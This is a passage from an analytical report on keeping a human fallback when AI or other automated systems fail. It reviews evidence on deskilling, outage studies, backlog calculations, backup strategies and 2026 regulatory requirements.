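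Official advice therefore rests largely on judgement. AMC PSO, a patient-safety organisation for teaching hospitals, based its 2017 guidelines, *EHR Downtime*, on published research and the consensus of a task force. In 2019, Larsen and colleagues wrote that US regulations required hospitals to have a contingency plan but gave no guidance on how to build one or check that it worked.

The death figures can't fill the gap because they combine every way an attack harms patients. Some of the extra deaths may have come from mistakes on paper charts, which practice could reduce. Others may have come from scanners that wouldn't run or laboratories that couldn't keep up, and a hospital needs spare equipment or fewer patients to deal with those problems. The earlier version of the study found larger increases in the 31 attacks that led to news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care. But a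 well-prepared hospital might have avoided those disruptions or diverted ambulances sooner, so this comparison doesn't separate the severity of the attack from the quality of the response.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could record how often hospitals practise and compare their outcomes after attacks, but this would require a great many attacks. Suppose that half the hospitals in the Medicare study had practised, and that practice halved the harm, so that deaths rose by 0.85 points in those hospitals and by 1.7 points in the others. Given the uncertainty in the published estimate, researchers would need about eight times as many attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospitals that practise may also have more money and better technicians, which would make practice look more useful than it is.

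*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* argues that a controlled study of a large breakdown would be neither feasible nor ethical. That is true of deliberately switching off the records, but researchers could assign drills at random. A hospital group could have half its wards practise on paper every three months while the rest follow their usual routine, then compare them during the planned downtimes that happen anyway. Observers could record how long each urgent result took to reach a doctor, how many samples had the wrong name and how many drug doses were late or incorrect. Such delays and errors are much more common than deaths, so the study could be far smaller than one that measured deaths.

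Planned downtime is short, usually announced and often at night, so such a trial would provide little evidence about the third week of an attack. It could still test whether practice improves the basic work. If practice made no difference to labels and drug charts over 90 minutes, hospitals would have less reason to expect it to save lives in a longer failure.

The CrowdStrike failure offers a faster but weaker test. The faulty update reached hundreds of hospitals on the same day, regardless of how often they had practised. Researchers could collect drill records from before July 2024 and check whether test results and treatment slowed down less, relative to each hospital's normal days, at hospitals that had practised more. They would need to allow for how many computers each hospital lost and how quickly its technicians repaired them.

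A new $2.4 million project led by Neprash may provide some relevant evidence. According to McDill (2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*), it will survey doctors at hospitals hit by ransomware to identify what helped them keep treating patients. Their accounts could suggest which preparations are worth testing, but doctors who went through one attack can't know how it would have gone with a different amount of practice.

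## Studies of people who lose access to AI

Hospital staff who lose their computers also lose access to patients' records, which skill can't replace. People who lose access to an AI model usually keep their files and most of their tools, but they lose help with work they used to do themselves or would have learned to do without AI.

The work of people who lose access to AI can suffer for different reasons. Someone whose ability hasn't changed will still produce less without the help. Others have lost a skill they once had, or never learned it. Some can do the work well but find it so slow and tedious that they put it off. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to know how well they performed before they had AI and to rule out other changes since then, but very few studies do both.

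### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that installed such software in late 2021. The clinics were part of a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

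In the three months before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed with the software off. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

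The clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

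The results on AI days are hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before the clinics installed it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger US study, in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. AI therefore seems to have added about five points there. If it had added as much in Poland, and the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate on AI days would have been about 33%. The shortfall was at least as large with the software on as with it off, so workload or a change in patients may have affected both kinds of day.

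Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and that trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

A few doctors also account for much of the change. Detection by the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, and unusually high rates often drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed.

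If the doctors did get worse, they probably hadn't forgotten how to find an adenoma, because they still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, far more practice than any drill would provide. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Such a change would still harm patients if the software failed, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

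### What happened when clinics removed the software

The Polish doctors never gave up AI completely. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through a period before AI, a period with it and a period after its removal. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

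| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before it had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

The trial can't rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, which is only slightly smaller than the fall in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed. The trial was also not randomised, because every doctor went through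 the periods in the same order.

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms and tracked results from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, so the result is reassuring about patients' care but less informative about AI's effect on doctors' skill.

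*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. So far, there is better evidence that detection falls because doctors lose the software's help than because they lose skill. If the software failed at a clinic that depended on it as much as the US facilities did, doctors there would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per hundred that day, even if their own skill had not declined.

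### Experiments that take AI away

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning some people to use AI and then taking it away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 people in three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

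After losing access to the assistant, people solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The accuracy gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

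In the second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless. Those who ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, although their scores at the start had been similar. The people who turned down help were probably more determined from the beginning, so at least part of the gap between the groups reflects differences between the people in them.

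Participants also had little reason to try. Their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping was a sensible way to finish early. An engineer whose plant is about to lose power would presumably persist for longer.

Other experiments lasted longer or used more realistic tasks:

- Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without it, but they scored 17% lower in the exam once the tutor was gone, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). A tutor designed to guide students instead of answering for them largely avoided this harm, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes.
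- At Anthropic, researchers had 52 software engineers complete a coding task, half of them with AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code.
- Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
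- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. Among their 211 participants, access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there after a week.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which describes the last two experiments, adds that the gains in Contractor and Reyes's study went mainly to people who asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they lost access. Here too, participants chose how to use the AI.

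Speed has received less attention than accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items correctly per minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. The researchers randomly varied how much a request cost but left people free to ask, so the difference may be due to slower solvers asking more often.

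Almost all these participants were learning something, and the groups without AI got practice that the AI groups missed. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people learn less from work they let AI do. This is relevant to Bainbridge's worry that a later generation will never acquire the manual skill. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an accountant or programmer with twenty years' experience loses existing skills, which would take a much longer experiment to test. Employers could also miss the problem for years if they only look at work that people do with AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study, found that after ChatGPT's release students appeared to get better at mathematical word problems when unsupervised, but did worse on them under supervision.

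### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers had no time to prepare, and many record their work publicly on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries who still had access.

The first estimate of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of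 their activity did not change significantly.

A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 people to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, though programmers closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced users, those who had opened accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. The boost faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise, though it may also just have distracted them.

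A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), covers the whole ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4% and that beginners' output depended on it most.

The two studies had opposite results for beginners. Timing may partly explain this, since a few days without a distraction could help someone who then gets stuck on a problem in the second week. The studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries. Both are limited because only one country had a ban. A public holiday or a big project that affected only Italians would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT, however large the sample.

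Many Italians soon found ways round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The first paper suggested that releases fell briefly because people spent time getting round the block. Employees whose companies prohibited such workarounds would have found it harder to regain access.

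None of this shows that programmers had lost skill. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, which was hardly enough time for their skills to fade. Bonabi and colleagues found that people took up new programming languages 8.4% less often without it. This suggests that suddenly losing AI can also interrupt learning, although using a language with ChatGPT's help is not the same as knowing it.

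### Outages and withdrawals since 2025

There is very little information about the people who used the AI services that failed in 2025 and 2026, although there is plenty about the services themselves. A major outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025. A customer whose second AI supplier also relied on Cloudflare could have lost both at once. The suppliers' incident records for the triple failure of September 2026 give the length of each outage, but not how many users carried on by hand, switched to another model or stopped working.

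Waiting may well have been the best choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report takes two hours to write with AI and six without. If the AI fails just as the writer starts and returns after three hours, waiting for it takes five hours in total, an hour less than writing by hand. Working by hand is faster only if the outage lasts more than four hours, the difference between the two writing times. But nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, so someone with a deadline in six hours has to begin by hand immediately to be sure of meeting it, even if outages are short on average.

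In withdrawals that last weeks or months, waiting is rarely possible. The cases differ mainly in how much notice people had and what they could use instead:

| Loss | Notice | Replacement | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | None | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a workaround | Programmers' public activity |
| Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Older Claude models | No systematic measure of users' work |
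| The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026 | About six months | Other suppliers' models | Progress of the migration |

One technology site reported a drop in accuracy after losing Fable 5. The drop came from the older model that replaced it, so it would have affected even a perfectly skilled user. Nobody seems to have published figures on how well people worked without AI during this withdrawal or the Pentagon's, probably because most of them switched to another model.

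The clearest report of lost skill after a withdrawal involves older technology, an automated accounting system without AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied a group of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. A single group can't show how common such forgetting is, but ten years of dependence is a much better test than three months in a clinic or fifteen minutes of working on fractions. Few people have used language models for even half that long.

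### Giving up AI on purpose

No organisation seems to have published the results of a drill in which its staff worked without AI. The closest equivalent for office work is a small diary study. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days. The results cover ten people, six of them students, who wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted help.

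Many of the effects participants described were inconveniences. One student put tasks off until the study was over and stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor. Several found ordinary web searches tiresome. Some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help in case they seemed a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. Participants also worked more slowly and underestimated how long tasks would take, so an English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

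A few comments suggest that participants lacked skills. A junior programmer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, and argue against treating it as skill loss. The study didn't test what participants could do before they used AI, so it can't show whether they had lost skills. All ten did say that using AI had got in the way of developing their skills.

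The student who couldn't code alone also said she would not have joined the study if an assignment had been due that week. Participants could arrange their work around the dates, as in any announced drill, and could quit at any time. The four days therefore probably went better than a real loss of AI access would have.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had a stronger design than this, though nobody ran it as a drill. Doctors lost access to AI while doing their normal jobs, and a national registry recorded the quality of their work before, during and after. They could fall back on a procedure they had each performed at least 100 times before the trial. An office whose newest staff have only done a task with AI would have no earlier period without AI to compare with.

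## What the precedents imply for keeping a human fallback for AI

The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 knew the work, still had the tools for it, and faced an obvious failure. Organisations that use AI may lack one or more of these advantages, so they need to check how far the precedents apply to them before they pay for drills.

### Testing the analogy

People did much of today's AI-assisted office work themselves until a few years ago, so many employers still have staff who remember how. The Navy was in a similar position when it resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, five years after stopping. That advantage shrinks as employers hire more people who have only worked with AI. Other work began with AI, such as checking every phone call to a large bank for signs of fraud. Nobody has a manual skill to preserve there, so the bank can only decide whether it can do without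 the checks for a while.

Users notice an outage almost at once, but a model can go wrong while its answers still look normal. Suppose a model starts to decide 2% of cases wrongly. Staff who recheck 20 random cases a day have a 33% chance of finding an error on the first day and an 87% chance within five days, provided they recognise every error they see. In an office with 1,000 cases a day, the model would make about 100 wrong decisions in those five days. Recognising an error takes some of the same skill as doing the work, so an organisation may want to keep people in practice even if it never plans to run the service by hand.

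AI probably differs most from the precedents in staffing. An airliner that loses its autopilot still has its pilots on board, and Japanese nuclear sites must scale back if they can't fill their emergency teams. Most employers face no such rule, and some adopt AI to reduce the number of people they need. Grid companies plan to have maintenance crews read meters if automation fails. An insurer could similarly have sales staff handle claims, but only if it had trained them beforehand.

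Organisations that lose AI often have better tools to fall back on than hospitals that lose their computers, because they still have their files and ordinary software. But they may have cancelled the older program that AI replaced, or let the manual go out of date. Programmers may also have to work with a large body of code that AI wrote and nobody on the team has read. They would then have the tools and the skill but lack the information they need, as Norsk Hydro's extrusion workers did without their order system.

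A second AI model may fail from the same cause as the first, because both may depend on the same cloud provider, network company or government. A sextant, by contrast, still works when a ship's generators flood. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 removed two of its models at once, although older ones kept running. An organisation can ask its suppliers what they depend on, but the suppliers may not know or want to say.

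### What a three-day outage does to a backlog

A hypothetical public office receives 1,000 benefit claims a day, and its staff can decide 1,200 a day with AI or 400 by hand. If the AI fails for three days, 600 claims a day go undecided, which leaves a backlog of 1,800. Once the AI returns, the office can clear only 200 old claims a day on top of the new ones, so it needs nine more days to catch up.

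In general, the time needed to clear the backlog is:

*R* = *D* × (*a* − *m*) / (*c* − *a*)

*D* is the length of the outage in days, *a* is the number of claims that arrive each day, *m* is the daily capacity by hand and *c* is the daily capacity with AI. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Situation | Backlog after three days | Further days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,800 | 9 |
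| Practice lets staff decide 500 claims a day by hand | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Job cuts leave a manual capacity of 200 a day | 2,400 | 12 |
| Overtime after the outage raises capacity with AI to 1,400 | 1,800 | 4.5 |

Even a drill that made everyone 25% faster by hand would save only a day and a half. To keep up with new claims, staff would have to work two and a half times as fast. They may still need practice to reach even 400 a day, or to avoid mistakes that somebody has to correct later, but practice can't make up for the missing people.

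Choosing which claims to do first helps far more. Suppose 300 of each day's claims are urgent because the claimant has no money for food or rent. If staff take claims in order of arrival, any claimant, urgent or not, may wait up to about 1.8 days. If staff take urgent claims first, they can decide all 300 on the day of arrival and still have time for 100 others. The backlog stays the same size but contains only ordinary claims, and the longest wait for those rises to about 2.6 days.

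This only works if staff can tell which claims are urgent. If the AI normally sorts them, staff will have to do that by hand too. If sorting a claim takes a tenth as long as deciding it, sorting 1,000 would use a quarter of the day's manual capacity, leaving just enough for the 300 urgent ones. A tick-box for urgency on the claim form might therefore be more useful than a training course.

A long withdrawal is much harder to handle. After 30 days the office would have 18,000 undecided claims and need another 90 days to clear them. If the AI never came back, the backlog would grow until the office hired people, found another system or reduced the work, for example by extending existing benefits for a few months instead of reviewing them.

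### Three positions

As a fallback, organisations can spend money on keeping people in practice, on other machines that can take over, or on a way to stop safely. Each option has defenders, though most of them were writing about older kinds of automation.

#### Keep people practised

People are unlikely to fail from the same cause as a language model. They can also respond to a failure that nobody planned for and prioritize cases when there isn't time for all of them. Bainbridge wanted regular practice for plant operators, Casner and colleagues for pilots, and O'Donnell and Chlaupek for Navy navigators. The experiments on CPR and on varied flight training suggest that practice improves performance, at least in simulations.

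Practice also doesn't have to disrupt service much. In the illustrative office, up to a quarter of the staff could work by hand on any one day without creating a backlog, because they would decide 100 claims and their colleagues 900. If everyone worked without AI for a whole day, the backlog would take three days to clear. The main weakness of this position is that practice needs enough people to do the work, and an employer that has cut its staff by 80% can't make up for the lost workers with training.

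#### Rely on different machines

A second model can restore most of the service within minutes, at full volume and without months of training. The Pentagon did this when it replaced Claude with other suppliers' models, and Netflix's engineers did something similar when they moved traffic away from a failed cloud region. EU lawmakers also favour this approach to some extent, since the AI Act lets designers make high-risk systems robust through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission's *Article 15*).

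A backup model helps only if the fault that stops the main model doesn't also stop the backup. Another company's model on the same cloud protects against a fault in the first model but not against a fault in the cloud. A smaller model on the organisation's own computers would keep working through either fault, and its supplier couldn't easily switch it off, but it might do the work less well. The organisation also has to test switching to the backup regularly. Transelec had a backup control centre in Chile, but its staff took more than two hours to bring it into service.

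#### Design for a safe stop

Running a service badly by hand can be more dangerous than stopping it. The Zurich control centre kept aircraft moving in degraded mode on the night of the 2002 collision. In November 2026 the FAA halted departures instead, and every aircraft already in the air landed safely. A safe stop needs fewer practised people and leaves less room for hurried mistakes. Bainbridge also favoured stopping where it is easy to do.

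The AI Act also supports this position. Its human oversight rules require that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state" (*Article 14*, in the online edition of the law from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). *Recital 75*, from the Act's explanatory preamble in the same edition, describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something abnormal happens. However, *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, warns that pressing a stop button may leave the system in an unsafe state, and recommends defining a safe state and testing how the system reaches it.

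For the benefits office, the safe state might be to keep paying current recipients and to accept new claims without deciding them. That could be tolerable for two days, but after a month it would leave many new claimants with nothing.

#### What if AI is better than any person?

Practising by hand can seem pointless when AI does the work better than any human expert. However often people practise, they will provide a worse service than the AI they replace, and the gap will widen as models improve. They may also be unable to tell when the AI is wrong, as Bainbridge argued about process computers.

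The usual reply is that a fallback only has to cover the essentials. A star sight is good enough to cross an ocean. After the cyberattack on Hillel Yaffe hospital, staff postponed elective operations but delivered about as many babies as usual. A company that uses AI to find flaws in its software can't match the AI by hand, but it can disconnect its most exposed systems until the AI is available again.

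This reply fails when a reduced service is useless. A star sight won't get a ship through a narrow strait, and a person who takes a minute to decide can't control a process that becomes dangerous in seconds. Such tasks need a second machine or a way to stop safely. If neither is reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build the system seems right for AI too.

### Evidence that would separate them

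An employer with many similar teams could compare practised people with machine backups. It could randomly assign some teams to practise doing the work by hand every three months, others to practise switching to a second model, and the rest to do neither. On an unannounced day, it would cut off the main model for a few hours and count how many essential cases each team completed correctly and on time. Repeating the test without the second model would show how much each team depended on it.

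The case for machine backups depends heavily on how often suppliers fail together. Suppose two suppliers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from shared causes, that rises to more than four and a half hours. Researchers could estimate the overlap from suppliers' incident records. Models can also make the same mistakes while running normally, so researchers should give both models the same difficult cases and count how often they give the same wrong answer.

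A safe stop is attractive if the harm from waiting grows slowly. Organisations could measure how fast it grows from past delays, for example by checking how many claimants missed a rent payment after waiting two days, a week or a month. If harm rises sharply after the first week, a stop would suit most outages but not a long withdrawal.

The three positions are mostly compatible, but they draw on the same budget. An office could stop work for an hour, switch to a second model if the first was still down, and keep enough practised staff to handle urgent claims if both failed. How much to spend on each depends on figures that few organisations have collected.

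### A fallback programme in steps

The precedents suggest a programme like this one, again using the benefits office as the example:

1. *List the essential tasks.* Managers ask which unfinished work would harm someone within a day, a week or a month. They also look for AI built into other systems, which slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude.
2. *Set a minimum service level.* This should be a number with a deadline, such as deciding all 300 urgent claims on the day they arrive. Managers also name the people who may declare an outage, postpone ordinary claims and approve overtime.
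3. *Keep tools and records usable.* Staff need current forms, rules, phone numbers and case files that they can open without the AI or its login system. Google's earthquake drill exposed backups that failed this test.
4. *Drill with hidden content.* Managers announce a three-month window but not the date or the problem. One drill might be an outage, the next a set of believable wrong answers in copies of old cases, and another a permanent withdrawal. Small groups can practise often, with an occasional short drill for the whole office to test whether people can coordinate. Someone outside the response has the authority to stop the drill.
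5. *Measure.* Observers record results from the first minute, before any coaching. They count the urgent claims decided on time, the errors that a later check finds and the minutes before anyone noticed the problem. A survey of how confident people felt can't replace these figures.
6. *Repair.* Each fault gets an owner and a date for fixing it. Greater Manchester Police missed this step after its 2016 exercise.
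7. *Repeat.* Managers start with a fixed interval, perhaps three months, and shorten it if people do badly at the start of the next drill. They also repeat the drill after a big change in staff or software.

The interval matters less if colleagues can cover for each other, as the earlier calculation for a team of five showed. The office may therefore do better to train ten people moderately well than three people very well, since two of the three could be on holiday.

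No organisation seems to have published results from a programme like this for AI. Steps 3 and 6 are cheap and have the clearest support, because real failures and exercises have repeatedly exposed dead batteries, unreachable backups and known problems that nobody fixed. The evidence for frequent drills is weaker because it comes from studies of other skills, so an employer should be prepared to cut them back if its own measurements show no benefit.

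### What law and guidance require in 2026

The main duties on human oversight in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that one reason was the lack of technical standards. Standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management. The amending law, which is on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, sets the first three dates below:

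| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, for example as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Singapore's guidelines for financial firms, first phase | 7 October 2027 |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an organisation could run an old system for years without these duties.

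Once the rules apply, designers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for faults and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

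The Act can thus force an organisation to withdraw a system at short notice, but none of these articles requires staff to be able to do the work without it. An overseer with the authority to stop a system may hesitate if nobody can handle the cases that would pile up.

Financial firms in the EU already face stricter continuity rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to the text on EUR-Lex, they must test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, and again after major changes to important systems. For services that support critical or important functions, they also need:

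- an exit plan, "sufficiently tested", for moving the service to another supplier or in-house without disrupting the business
- a contract that makes the supplier continue the service during a transition period
- an assessment of whether the supplier would be hard to replace, or whether the firm relies too much on one supplier or several closely connected ones.

DORA also requires EU supervisors to write detailed standards for continuity tests. The tests must cover a drop in service quality to an unacceptable level, a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's country. A bank that tested for all of these would have considered something close to the Fable 5 suspension. But a transition period in a contract may be of little use if a government forbids the supplier to keep providing the service.

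Regulators can also cause a withdrawal by ordering financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend a service from a supplier that EU supervisors have designated as critical. They must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans, which is more notice than Anthropic's customers got.

A bank could meet these DORA requirements by switching to a second machine. The rules require digital resilience training for all employees, but they don't require staff to practise the bank's essential work by hand. They come closer to this for central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds. A depository must have a second site with adequate staff as well as equipment.

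Guidance on how the rules apply to AI is newer. In December 2025 the German financial regulator BaFin explained how firms should manage technology risks when they use AI, including risks from outside suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* (2025)). The guidance is not binding (PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, covers redundancy and backup plans in its *Robustness guideline*.

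Singapore's central bank issued AI risk-management guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI (Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Firms remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The expectations on oversight take effect in October 2027, and the expectations on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later (Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).
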